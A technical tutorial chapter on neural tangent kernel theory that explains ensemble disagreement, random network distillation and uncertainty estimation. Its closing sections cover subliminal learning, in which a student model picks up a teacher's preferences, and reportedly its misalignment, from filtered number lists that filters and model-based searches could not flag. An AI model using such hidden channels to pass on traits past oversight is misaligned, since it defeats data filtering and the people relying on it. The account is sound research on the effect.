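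## Different starting weights: why trained networks disagree on unfamiliar inputs

It is hard to say which weights in the later layers of a deep network stay near their initial values. Tracking the network's outputs instead of its weights avoids part of this difficulty. For very wide networks, a formula gives the trained student's output on any input, and the untrained student's output appears explicitly in it.

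### The neural tangent kernel

A small step in the parameters changes the output on an input $x$ by approximately the dot product of that step with $\nabla f_\theta(x)$. The step is itself a combination of gradients at the training inputs, so with squared error

$$f_{t+1}(x) - f_t(x) \approx -2\eta \sum_{i=1}^n \big(f_t(x_i) - y_i\big)\, \Theta_t(x, x_i), \qquad \Theta_t(x,x') = \nabla f_{\theta_t}(x) \cdot \nabla f_{\theta_t}(x').$$

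The function $\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how far training on one input moves the output on another. For a linear model it is $x \cdot x'$ and stays fixed, but in a network it normally changes during training.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved in 2018 that, with suitably scaled weights, the kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, illustrate the reason with a network with one hidden layer of $n$ units. Its gradient has length of order 1, but its second derivatives are only of order $\sqrt{\log n / n}$. The parameters of a wide network can therefore move far enough to fit the data while the gradients hardly change.

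Let $X$ be the list of training inputs and $Y$ the list of targets. With a constant kernel, each step multiplies the training errors $f(X) - Y$ by $I - 2\eta\,\Theta(X,X)$, just as in the linear case. If this matrix of kernel values is invertible and the step size is small enough, the errors shrink to zero. The changes in the output on $x$ then form a geometric series, which adds up to

$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(Y - f_0(X)\big).$$

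Here $f_0$ is the initial function, the one that the untrained network computes.

Suppose there is a single training input with target $Y = 1$, on which the untrained student outputs 0.4. On a new input $x$ it outputs $-0.5$. If $\Theta(X,X) = 1$ and $\Theta(x,X) = 0.2$, the trained student outputs

$$-0.5 + 0.2 \times (1 - 0.4) = -0.38.$$

Training corrected the output on the training input by 0.6 and moved the output on $x$ by a fifth of that. (Equation 6 of Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, prints a minus sign before the correction. That would give $-0.62$ on $x$, and $-0.2$ instead of 1 on the training input itself.)

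A second student starts with outputs of $-0.1$ on the training input and $0.7$ on $x$. Training raises its output on $x$ to $0.7 + 0.2 \times 1.1 = 0.92$. Both students now output 1 on the training input, but their outputs on $x$ differ by 1.3, slightly more than the 1.2 before training.

If the kernel between $x$ and every training input is zero, the correction vanishes and training leaves the output at $x$ unchanged, so $f_\infty(x) = f_0(x)$. This requires the gradient at $x$ to be orthogonal to the gradient at every training input, and orthogonal inputs are not enough to guarantee that. In a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, standard normal weights and no biases, the kernel of a length-1 input with itself is 1, and the kernel between two orthogonal length-1 inputs is $1/(2\pi)$, or about 0.16. The second value is not zero because ReLU activations are never negative,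 so the activations of two orthogonal inputs still overlap.

### The spread of an ensemble

Writing $A$ for $\Theta(x,X)\Theta(X,X)^{-1}$ and rearranging the formula gives

$$f_\infty(x) = A\,Y + \big[f_0(x) - A f_0(X)\big].$$

The first term is the same for all students trained on the same data. The bracket depends on the random initial weights and not on the targets. In this limit, two students with different initial weights would therefore differ by the same amount on $x$ whichever teacher they both copied.

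A deep ensemble makes use of such differences. It consists of several networks trained on the same data from independent starts, and a large variance among their outputs serves as a warning that the input is unfamiliar. In an infinitely wide network, the initial function is a Gaussian random function with mean zero. If $\kappa(x,x')$ is the covariance of its values at two inputs, the variance of the trained outputs on $x$ is

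$$\sigma^2(x) = \kappa(x,x) - 2A\,\kappa(X,x) + A\,\kappa(X,X)A^\top.$$

In the example with one training input, suppose the initial outputs have variance 0.4 on both the training input and $x$, and covariance 0.1. With $A = 0.2$, the ensemble variance on $x$ after training is $0.4 - 0.04 + 0.016 = 0.376$, so training removes only 6% of the initial variance. On the training input, $A = 1$ and the variance after training is zero.

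The variance measures how much the students disagree, which is only part of their possible error. Where the kernel is near zero, their average output is near zero, but the teacher's output could be anything. The linear student's expected error had the same two parts, one from its random starting weights and one from what the data don't determine about the teacher, and an ensemble can detect only the first.

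### Random network distillation

An ensemble of ten networks takes ten times as much compute to train as one network. Random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2019, needs only one trained network. It uses a teacher network with fixed random weights. A student with the same architecture but its own random starting weights learns to copy the teacher's outputs on the training inputs. After training, the student's squared error is small on familiar inputs and usually larger elsewhere, so a large error suggests that an input is unfamiliar. The teacher's outputs are meaningless, but they can be computed for any input, so the error can be measured without knowing a correct answer.

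The kernel formula shows what this error measures. Let $u$ be the student, $g$ the teacher and $\epsilon = u - g$. Training moves the error on the training inputs to zero, so

$$\epsilon_\infty(x) = \epsilon_0(x) - A\,\epsilon_0(X).$$

This is the bracket from the ensemble formula with $\epsilon_0$ in place of $f_0$. The initial error is the difference between two independent random functions with the same covariance $\kappa$, so its covariance is $2\kappa$. The expected squared error is thus twice the ensemble variance:

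$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\epsilon_\infty(x)^2\big] = \sigma^2(x).$$

In the example, the expected squared error is 0.752, and half of it is 0.376. The factor of one half appears in Theorem 3.4 of Zanger and colleagues. It is missing from the equation in their Corollary 3.2, although the proof sketch below the corollary includes the division by 2.

Theorem 3.4 covers the version used in practice, in which teacher and student have $K$ outputs each and the novelty signal is the average squared error over all of them. At infinite width, the outputs are independent even though they share their hidden layers. Half the average squared error then has the same distribution as the sample variance of $K+1$ separately trained networks. Both are random estimates of $\sigma^2(x)$ with a typical relative error of $\sqrt{2/K}$, which is 50% for 8 outputs and about 6% for 512.

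Zanger and colleagues checked the result on networks of finite width, with 10 training and 5,000 test points drawn from a three-dimensional Gaussian. The gap between the two measures fell steeply as the layers became wider and was already shrinking at widths used in practice. The experiment confirms the algebra on a toy problem, but they leave open how the two measures are related in finite networks that learn features.

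An ensemble trained by gradient descent does not give a Bayesian posterior, because its variance mixes two different kernels, $\kappa$ and $\Theta$. Zanger and colleagues found a teacher that removes the mismatch. They take the student's initial gradient at $x$ and form its dot product with a fixed random vector whose last-layer entries are zero. The covariance of the initial error is then $\Theta$ itself, and after training the error has variance

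$$\Theta(x,x) - \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,\Theta(X,x),$$

the exact posterior variance for a Gaussian process with kernel $\Theta$.

*Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede et al., 2025) extends the idea to estimating uncertainty about an action's long-term results. It treats the random teacher's outputs as long-term values and calculates the rewards that would produce them. The student then learns values from those rewards. If the agent's plan leads to an action that never occurs in the data, the student can't recover the teacher's values for the steps before it, even when the data cover those steps thoroughly. The student's error at those steps therefore indicates missing data later in the plan. On a set of grid-world tasks where an agent had to decline the ones it couldn't do, this method did about as well as large ensembles.

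### Gradients outside the training span

The posterior variance above has a simple geometric meaning. If $P$ is the projection onto the span of the training gradients, it equals

$$\|(I-P)\nabla f(x)\|^2,$$

the squared length of the part of the new input's gradient that lies outside that span. An input whose gradient lies entirely inside the span gets zero. If all gradients have length 1 and there is one training input, a kernel value of 0.2 gives 0.96 and a kernel value of 0.9 gives 0.19.

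Computing this squared length directly is impractical for a large network, since it requires inverting a matrix with a row for each output on each training example. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, estimate it by sampling. They replace a trained network with its first-order approximation around the trained parameters, which is linear in the parameters. They then add Gaussian noise to the parameters and run gradient descent on the training data again. As with the linear student, gradient descent removes only the noise inside the gradient span. The variance of the outputs on $x$ across several repetitions estimates the squared length multiplied by the variance of the noise.

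This method deliberately creates a frozen component and measures its effect. It uses the trained network's kernel, so it reflects the features the network has learned. However, it explores only the solutions around one trained network, and separately trained networks can differ in other ways.

Wilson and colleagues compared several methods of telling familiar from unfamiliar images, using LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. They scored each method by the probability that it gives an unfamiliar image a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one. On MNIST, this probability was 0.89 for a single network, 0.93 for their method and 0.93 for a deep ensemble. On Fashion MNIST, the figures were 0.84, 0.90 and 0.88. Their method's sampling took 106 seconds on MNIST on top of the original training, compared with 2,845 seconds for the ensemble. These classifiers were trained with cross-entropy,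 which the theorem behind the method doesn't cover, so the results are evidence that the method works outside the cases where it has been proved to work.

GradOrth, the detector that Behpour and colleagues built from the last layer's main activation directions, needs even fewer resources. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, it needs ten random images from each of the 1,000 classes to find directions that capture 97% of the activations' squared size. With a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, it also accepted an average of 18.6% of unfamiliar images across four datasets. The next best method accepted 22.7%, and using the network's own confidence score accepted 67.0%.

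The score is the length of the projected gradient. A last-layer gradient has the form $\delta h^\top$, so its projection has length $\|\delta\|\,\|Ph\|$. An input can score low because its activation vector $h$ points outside the main directions, because $h$ is short, or because the error signal $\delta$ is small. The good results therefore don't show that orthogonality alone distinguishes unfamiliar images.

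### From squared error to classification

The formula for $f_\infty$ assumes squared error, but most classifiers train with cross-entropy on one-hot labels, which give the correct class probability 1 and the others 0. With this loss, the scores before the softmax grow without limit, as they do for the linear student on hard labels. The parameters keep moving, so the argument that the kernel stays constant no longer holds.

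Suppose the output in the example with one training input is the score for one of two classes. Even if the kernel did stay constant, training would eventually outweigh the initial function's prediction on $x$. When the score on the training input has risen from 0.4 to $z$, the score on $x$ is $-0.5 + 0.2(z - 0.4)$. The predicted class of $x$ changes when this score turns positive, which happens once $z$ exceeds 2.9. At that point the student gives the training input a probability of about 95% of belonging to the scored class. If the kernel value between the two inputs were exactly zero, the predicted class of $x$ would never change.

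Plenk and colleagues prove that the theory holds again if the target probabilities are all strictly positive, or if training adds the penalty $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$, which pulls the parameters back towards their initial values. With the first change, a target of 0.9 in the example corresponds to a score of 2.2, so the student stops there and outputs $-0.14$ on $x$. In both cases, the gap between the network and its first-order approximation is at most of order $(\log n)^c/\sqrt n$ throughout training, for some constant $c$. This bound applies to the scores before the softmax, whereas an earlier result that the kernel can't stay constant when the last layer is a softmax concerned the probabilities after it.

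In distillation, the targets meet the theorem's condition if the student copies the teacher's softmax probabilities, which are always strictly positive, but not if it copies only the teacher's decisions. However, the width the theorem requires grows as the probabilities approach 0 or 1, so the student must be much wider for the theorem to apply when the teacher is very confident.

With the penalty, the trained output satisfies

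$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\Theta(x,X)\,\nabla C\big(f_\infty(X)\big),$$

where $C$ is the loss as a function of the outputs on the training data. The initial function again survives wherever the kernel is zero. Ordinary weight decay would not preserve it, because it pulls the weights towards zero instead of towards $\theta_0$.

Plenk and colleagues tested this with a four-layer network that classified MNIST digits as odd or even. The kernel diverged with one-hot labels. With softened labels it stabilized, but only after moving noticeably from its initial value. With the penalty at $\beta = 0.01$, it stayed almost constant even in fairly narrow networks. The May 2026 result therefore means the kernel formula can apply to some classifiers, though not to a standard one trained on one-hot labels without a penalty.

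### Different seeds in real networks

Experiments easily confirm the qualitative prediction that networks trained from different starts agree on familiar inputs and disagree on others. In a well-known early example, McCoy, Min and Linzen (*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, 2019) fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples of the same kind as the training data. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on sentence pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second.

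*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) gives an even sharper contrast. It cites a standard deviation of 0.1% in ImageNet accuracy across 50 seeds. Certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a proof shows that no small change flips the prediction, had a standard deviation of 28.8% across ten seeds.

McCoy and colleagues started all their runs from the same pretrained BERT weights. The runs differed in the random initial weights of the small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples. The order doesn't affect the final result when the kernel is constant and training can reach a minimum, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the order from that of the classifier's weights. These results therefore don't show that the initial function causes the disagreement.

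*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) separated the effects of initial weights and data order for a language model with 300 million parameters, training five models for each condition. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent, varying both should have given about 0.0105. These estimates are rough because there were so few models, but they are consistent with an unstable training process in which any small difference grows until it reaches a typical size. Averaging the outputs of models that differed only in data order also improved the loss slightly more than averaging models that differed only in initial weights. Different seeds therefore produce some variation that doesn't come from the initial function, at least in runs that stop before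 convergence.

The BERT runs also provide direct evidence against a constant kernel. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes Juneja and colleagues' finding that the runs that handled these sentences relatively well and the runs that failed lie in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them. A network with a constant kernel is linear in its parameters, so if two parameter vectors both fit the data, every point on the straight line between them does too, and separate basins can't exist. The BERT runs must therefore have left the regime where the formula holds.

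Trained networks also learn features, which means that their gradients, and therefore the kernel, change substantially during training. An input that initially had little in common with the training data can come to share features with it, or the reverse. The features a network learns may depend on chance, and two networks with different features can extend the same training data differently.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was correctly nested, or had neither property, so a network could classify the strings by counting or by checking the nesting. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on such strings. On strings with equal numbers but incorrect nesting, most networks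 followed one rule or the other quite consistently. Which rule a network followed depended on the number of layers, the weight decay and the random seed.

In a few one-layer networks trained without weight decay, the answers on unfamiliar strings instead depended only on whether the first symbol was an opening parenthesis. This shortcut gets only three quarters of the familiar strings right, so these networks can't have been using it there. Many other one-layer networks gave answers that matched the shortcut on unfamiliar strings for a while early in training. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is left over from early training, and that later training suppressed it only where the training data required this. If so, the networks' behavior outside the training data comes from an early stage of learning rather than from the initial function. No one-layer network with weight decay ended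 up with the shortcut.

The most thorough recent test is in Yang and Park's *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026). They pretrained 278 transformers on statements about distances and other geometric relations between 5,175 cities, identified only by code names. They then fine-tuned each network to compute an angle defined by four cities. The four cities in each fine-tuning example were either all in the Americas or all outside them, while the test questions mixed the two groups. The networks' final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50.

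To compare the sources of randomness, Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the networks with 14 different data orders each. The order mattered much less than the pretraining seed, except for networks near the border between generalising and failing. They also took ten runs and combined the initial weights of each with the data order of every other. A run's original score predicted neither how its initial weights did with other data orders nor how its data order did with other initial weights. Success in this experiment therefore depended on the combination of initial weights and data order, which is hard to reconcile with an account based on the initial function alone.

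The cause was the internal map of the cities that each network had formed. When Yang and Park supplied the true coordinates inside the network during pretraining and fine-tuning, accuracy on mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90, but with shuffled coordinates it stayed at 0.17. An infinitely wide network with a constant kernel can't form such a map, because its features never change.

### Drift towards a constant

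*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports that as inputs became less like the training data, networks' outputs often moved towards a single value, close to the best constant prediction. This is the output that would minimise the average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. With squared error it is the mean target, and with cross-entropy it is the frequency of each class. If the initial function survived on all unfamiliar inputs, the outputs there would instead be scattered and arbitrary.

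They observed this drift on eight datasets of images and text, with three loss functions and with both convolutional networks and transformers. They measured how unfamiliar a dataset was by training a small separate model to tell it apart from the training data. Some of the networks predicted a mean and a variance. Their predicted variance rose on unfamiliar inputs, as the best constant prediction requires, so the drift isn't simply outputs shrinking to zero.

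Kang and colleagues trace the effect to the later layers. In a trained network, the weight matrices respond strongly to a few directions, and the activations for familiar inputs lie mostly along them. Activations for rotated or noisy images overlap less with these directions. The signal therefore weakens from layer to layer, until the biases, which don't depend on the input, determine most of the output. When Kang and colleagues set the activations near the end of the network to zero, the remaining output was close to the best constant prediction.

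The kernel formula can produce part of this drift too. Return to the wide ReLU network in which orthogonal inputs have a kernel value of 0.16, and suppose it trains on 100 mutually orthogonal inputs of length 1. For a new input orthogonal to all of them, the formula gives

$$f_\infty(x) \approx f_0(x) + 0.95\,\big(\bar Y - \bar f_0\big),$$

where $\bar Y$ is the mean target and $\bar f_0$ the mean initial output on the training inputs. Each training example moves the output on $x$ only slightly, but together they move it almost all the way from the initial average to the mean target. Averaged over random starts, the output is 95% of the mean target. Individual students still scatter around that value, with a little over two thirds of the initial variance.

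So a drift towards a constant is compatible with a surviving initial function. But in Kang and colleagues' networks, the individual predictions also came closer to the constant, which the formula doesn't explain unless the initial outputs were small. Their theoretical analysis covers the opposite extreme from the constant kernel, where networks with biases only in the last layer are trained with a classification loss for so long that the weights grow much larger than they were at the start. In sufficiently deep and wide networks of this kind, the weight matrices approach rank one, and an activation vector orthogonal to the one remaining direction produces almost no output. How much of the initial function remains in an ordinary network should therefore depend on the scale of the initial weights and the length of training.

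Kang and colleagues also show how to use the drift. They trained a network to predict the reward for each possible answer, with +1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for every class and 0 for declining. As the images became noisier, the network's predictions drifted towards these values, so it declined more often, even though it had not been trained on noisy images. An ordinary classifier's predictions drifted towards the class frequencies instead, and it still picked a class.

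The drift doesn't occur for adversarial inputs, which are designed to produce a wrong answer, and Kang and colleagues don't have a complete account of when to expect it. It also concerns inputs of ordinary size, whereas *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reviews what happens when the numbers become very large. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. The outermost regions have no outer edge, so along any ray from the origin the output eventually follows a straight line, which usually rises or falls without limit. In a network without biases, multiplying an input by ten multiplies the output by exactly ten, including whatever part of it comes from the initial weights.

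Ensembles may not reveal these errors. Rocha and colleagues trained networks on a wave whose frequency changes with distance from the origin and tested them far outside the training region. For 56.3% of the distant test points, a model that recovered the exact rule could determine the answer from the training data alone, but ensembles of deep networks were confidently wrong on those points. Different starting weights make networks disagree, but networks with the same architecture and data can also share a mistake, so their agreement does not show that they are right.

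## Teacher and student with the same starting weights

Networks that start from different random weights can agree on inputs like their training data and disagree on other inputs. If a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, training it to copy the teacher on one kind of input can also make it agree with the teacher on very different inputs. The student can also pick up an ability or a preference that is never mentioned in its training data.

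### Traits in unrelated data

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) discovered this effect in language models and named it. In their main experiment, they used a system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) to tell a model to love owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists of numbers. After fine-tuning, this student named the owl as its favourite animal much more often than before.

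The experiment also worked with other animals, trees, and misaligned behaviour, and when the teacher wrote code or mathematical reasoning instead of numbers. *Nature* published a version of the work in 2026.

Transfer fails when teacher and student come from different base models. This is the best evidence against the explanation that hints survived the filter, since a hint with an ordinary meaning should affect any capable model. Misalignment also still transferred after Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666, and language models that searched the data for hidden traits could not find them reliably.

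### A small step towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about networks in general. Teacher and student both start at $\theta_0$. The teacher takes one small gradient step on some loss $L_T$, to $\theta_0 + \Delta$. The student then takes one gradient step $s$ towards copying the teacher's outputs, on any inputs. The theorem is that $s \cdot \Delta$ is never negative if the teacher's step is small enough. If the product is positive, the student's step also lowers $L_T$, a loss that the student never trains on.

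The proof is short for squared error. Let $f(\theta)$ be the list of the network's outputs on the student's training inputs, and let $J$ be the Jacobian of these outputs at $\theta_0$. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by $r = f(\theta_0 + \Delta) - f(\theta_0)$. The student's gradient step is then $s = 2\eta J^\top r$, so

$$s \cdot \Delta = 2\eta\, r \cdot (J\Delta).$$

If $J\Delta = 0$, the product is exactly zero. In that case the student's inputs cannot detect the teacher's change, because to first order it has no effect on the outputs there. Otherwise $r \approx J\Delta$ for a small $\Delta$, which gives

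$$s \approx 2\eta J^\top J \Delta, \qquad s \cdot \Delta \approx 2\eta \|J\Delta\|^2 > 0.$$

The error in this approximation shrinks with the cube of the length of $\Delta$, while the main term shrinks only with the square, so the sign is correct once $\Delta$ is small enough.

The claim about the loss follows because $\Delta$ is a negative multiple of $\nabla L_T(\theta_0)$, so a small enough step with a positive component along $\Delta$ reduces $L_T$. If the student is trained to match softmax probabilities with cross-entropy, $J^\top J$ becomes $J^\top H J$, where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the cross-entropy with respect to the scores. The argument still works because $H$ has no negative eigenvalues.

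The guarantee covers the teacher's loss as a whole, not the student's agreement with the teacher on every input. Suppose two linear models start with zero weights, the teacher's weights move by $\Delta = (-1, 1)$, and the student then trains to copy the teacher on the input $(1, 0)$. The student eventually learns $(-1, 0)$, which has a positive dot product with $\Delta$. But on $(1, 1)$, where both models output 0 before the student trained, the student now outputs $-1$ while the teacher still outputs 0.

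This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a teacher that takes one gradient step on the input $(1, 1)$ moves along $(1, 1)$. With $\Delta = (1, 1)$, the student would learn $(1, 0)$ and pick up half of the teacher's change on the input $(1, 1)$. But after many teacher steps, $\Delta$ is usually not a multiple of the gradient at $\theta_0$, so the guarantee about the loss no longer applies.

### The part of the teacher's change that reaches the student

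The linear result shows where the student ends up if it keeps training. Close to $\theta_0$, the network is approximately linear in its parameters, so copying the teacher is the same problem as for the linear student, with the gradients $\nabla f_{\theta_0}(x_i)$ as inputs, $\Delta$ as the teacher's weights and a start at zero. The student's movement away from $\theta_0$ converges to

$$\delta_\infty = P\Delta,$$

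where $P$ now projects onto the span of the gradients at the student's own training inputs. Since $\Delta \cdot P\Delta = \|P\Delta\|^2$, the total movement also has a non-negative product with $\Delta$. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, use a version of this projection with a small penalty on the student's movement, and study it in both ordinary and quantum neural networks.

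On a new input $x$, the teacher's output has changed by $\nabla f_{\theta_0}(x) \cdot \Delta$ and the student's by $\nabla f_{\theta_0}(x) \cdot P\Delta$. The student's output can change even if $x$ doesn't resemble the training inputs, as long as the gradient at $x$ overlaps with the gradients at those inputs.

For example, suppose that all gradients have length 1 and the teacher takes a step along the gradient at $x$ that raises its output there by 1. The student trains on a single unrelated input, whose gradient has a dot product of 0.2 with the gradient at $x$. The teacher's step also raises its output on the unrelated input by 0.2. To match this, the student moves by 0.2 along the gradient at the unrelated input, which raises its output on $x$ by $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$.

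If the dot product is $-0.2$, the teacher's output on the unrelated input falls by 0.2. The student moves the opposite way along that input's gradient, and its output on $x$ again rises by 0.04. The sign doesn't matter because the rise is the square of the dot product. With 20 such inputs, each with a dot product of $0.2$ or $-0.2$ and with gradients orthogonal to one another, the rises add up to 0.8. The student has then learned most of what the teacher learned about $x$ from inputs that individually have little to do with it.

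### Why the start has to be shared

In a linear model, the gradients don't depend on the weights, so changing the teacher's weights by $\Delta$ changes the student's final weights by $P\Delta$, whatever weights the student started with.

A network's gradients depend on its parameters. Training the teacher on $x$ changes its outputs on the unrelated inputs through the dot products between gradients at the teacher's starting weights. Training the student on those outputs then changes its output on $x$ through the dot products at its own starting weights. Suppose the two networks start independently and each dot product is 0.2 or $-0.2$ at random. Each of the 20 inputs contributes the product of its two dot products, 0.04 or $-0.04$, so the total is typically about 0.18, positive or negative, instead of the 0.8 that shared starting weights give. The student also has to remove the initial difference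 between its outputs and the teacher's, which is usually much larger than the change from training the teacher on $x$.

In very wide networks, the tangent kernel between two inputs is nearly the same for any random starting weights, so ordinary distillation on related inputs doesn't need a shared start. But as the width grows to infinity, the kernel between two different outputs goes to zero, so in that limit a student that copies one output on a fixed set of training inputs would learn nothing about another. Transfer between outputs therefore relies on the accidental gradient overlaps of a network of finite width, and these depend on $\theta_0$.

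### Digits learned from noise

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated such a transfer in a small MNIST classifier. The network has ten outputs for the digit classes and a few auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on labelled digits, using only the class outputs. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and trains to match only the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. It learns to classify digits without training on digit images, labels or class outputs.

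The teacher's training sends no gradient to the weights of the auxiliary outputs, so those weights keep exactly their initial values, and the auxiliary outputs change only because the hidden layers change. The student's training sends no gradient to the weights of the class outputs, so the student classifies digits by applying its initial random class weights to a hidden layer that training has changed.

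In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested which parts matter. Their network has 20 auxiliary outputs, which they call ghost outputs, and one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units. The teacher reached 96.4% accuracy on test digits.

| Student | Accuracy on test digits |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.37% |
| Same start as the teacher, all weights trainable | 75.16% |
| Same start, only the hidden layer trainable | 73.11% |
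| Same start, only the auxiliary output weights trainable | 8.37% |
| Different start | 9.52% |

The student that trained only its auxiliary output weights scored exactly the same as the untrained one, because those weights do not affect the class outputs.

Zhang and Chen measured the projection directly in a network with 128 hidden units and six auxiliary outputs. With 102,400 noise images, $P\Delta$ had 97% of the length of the teacher's total movement $\Delta$ and retained 93% of its first-order effect on digit classification. Even unlimited noise images could not recover all of $\Delta$, because the auxiliary outputs don't depend on the teacher's changes to its class weights.

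A second experiment used ordinary outputs and images. The teacher and student started from the same network, which could classify MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing. Zhang and Chen then trained the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, and trained the student to copy only the teacher's digit outputs on 5,000 digits.

This gives 50,000 equations for a network with 3,240 parameters, but the projection recovered only 56% of the length of the teacher's movement and 45% of its first-order effect on the confusion. More equations do not help if their gradients do not cover the relevant directions. The student confused the two classes about 41% as often as the teacher, with large differences between runs. Small convolutional networks passed on almost none of the confusion, and wider fully connected networks passed on less than narrow ones.

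### The kernel between two kinds of output

Li and colleagues derived a formula that shows how a digit lesson passes through the noise. Let $g(x)$ be the activations of the last hidden layer, $J_g(x)$ their Jacobian with respect to the weights below, and $W_z$ and $W_h$ the weights of the class and auxiliary outputs. The feature kernel

$$K_g(x, x') = J_g(x)\, J_g(x')^\top$$

measures how training on $x'$ moves the hidden activations on $x$. If the teacher takes one step of size $\eta_T$ on a digit $x_o$ and the student one step of size $\eta$ on a noise image $x_u$, the student's class outputs on the digit change by

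$$\Delta z(x_o) \approx -\eta\,\eta_T\, M M^\top \nabla_z \ell, \qquad M = W_z\, K_g(x_o, x_u)\, W_h^\top,$$

where $\ell$ is the teacher's loss on the digit.

The matrix $M^\top$ converts the teacher's correction on the digit into a change in the auxiliary outputs on noise. The matrix $M$ converts the student's copy of that change back into a change in the class outputs on the digit. This is the matrix version of multiplying 0.2 by itself. Because $MM^\top$ has no negative eigenvalues, the student's loss on the digit can't rise, to first order. If the teacher and student had started with different weights, the product would contain two unrelated matrices, and the loss could rise or fall.

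For a single hidden layer of ReLU units with biases, the feature kernel is a diagonal matrix. Its entry for a unit is $x_o \cdot x_u + 1$ if both images activate the unit, and zero otherwise. A hidden unit can therefore contribute to the transfer from teacher to student only if it is active on both the digit and the noise.

The rank of $MM^\top$ is at most the number of auxiliary outputs, which Li and colleagues describe as a bottleneck. Accuracy rose sharply as they increased the outputs from one to ten, and levelled off at about 83%. However, the rank limit applies to each noise image separately. Different noise images activate different hidden units, so the sum over many images can have a higher rank. This allows a few auxiliary outputs to convey information about ten classes.

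The student learned more from uniform or Gaussian noise than from real digits. Shuffled-pixel digits and a constant grey image worked even worse than real digits or failed. Li and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of structured images. They expect the feature kernel between these images and the test digits to be close to zero in important directions.

The kernel as a whole can't be near zero for real digits, because two digits usually overlap more than a digit and a noise image do. Training speed may explain the result better. Digit images vary strongly in a few directions and very little in most others, while noise varies equally in every direction. In five epochs, a student trained on digits may therefore learn only the part of the teacher's change that shows up in the few directions where digits vary strongly. Li and colleagues did not test whether longer training on digits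 would close the gap.

### Hundreds of small pushes

The theorem covers only the student's first step. After that, the student's gradients differ from those at $\theta_0$, and a later step could in principle undo the progress. Li and colleagues extended their formula to many steps, where one term keeps the form $MM^\top$ but others arise from the drift of the gradients and from the teacher's other training examples. Li and colleagues expect these other terms to average out but have not proved it.

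In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) compared the student's gradient at each of about 300 steps with the gradient that would improve digit classification. Their network had two hidden layers of 256 units and three auxiliary outputs, and they trained it with 100 random seeds. Students reached 55.28% accuracy on average, with individual runs ranging from 26% to 76%.

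The two gradients had a positive dot product on 78% of the steps, but the average cosine of the angle between them was only 0.0075. Two random vectors with about 270,000 entries, the number of parameters in this network, typically have a cosine of around 0.002, either positive or negative. The alignment was strongest early in training, when the student also improved fastest.

To test whether this slight alignment causes the learning, Kitkana and Arora removed the component of the student's gradient along the digit gradient whenever it would have improved digit classification. Average accuracy fell to 10.14%, while the student copied the auxiliary outputs as well as before. This is good evidence that the first-order effect matters, but the test is biased toward low accuracy because they kept the component on steps where it would have made digit classification worse. The loss on digits did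 rise markedly in these runs. Removing the component on every step would give a fairer estimate of how much the learning depends on it.

Reducing the alignment temporarily is much less effective. Kitkana and Arora added a penalty that held the auxiliary outputs close to their initial values during the first epoch and then faded out. The students learned more slowly at first but still reached 48.97%.

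The transfer also depends on how far the teacher has moved from $\theta_0$. Zhang and Chen trained teachers with increasing step sizes. The students' accuracy first rose, because there was more to transfer, and then fell once the teachers had moved too far for the linear approximation to hold.

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) gives a condition that doesn't require a small teacher step. The paper adds up the changes in a measure of the trait over the whole run and splits the total into a signal $S$ and a remainder $N$. If $S$ is larger than $|N|$, the trait has increased, even if individual steps are noisy and only weakly related to it. The condition follows from the triangle inequality, so its usefulness depends on whether one can estimate $S$ and $N$ in advance.

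### Preferences in a language model

Li and colleagues found a strong effect in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. The teacher's system prompt told it to love cats, and the student trained on up to 10,000 of the teacher's number lists. When asked for their favourite animal, the original model answered "cat" 3.1% of the time and the student 91.1%. A control student that trained on numbers from a teacher without the cat prompt answered "cat" 2.9% of the time.

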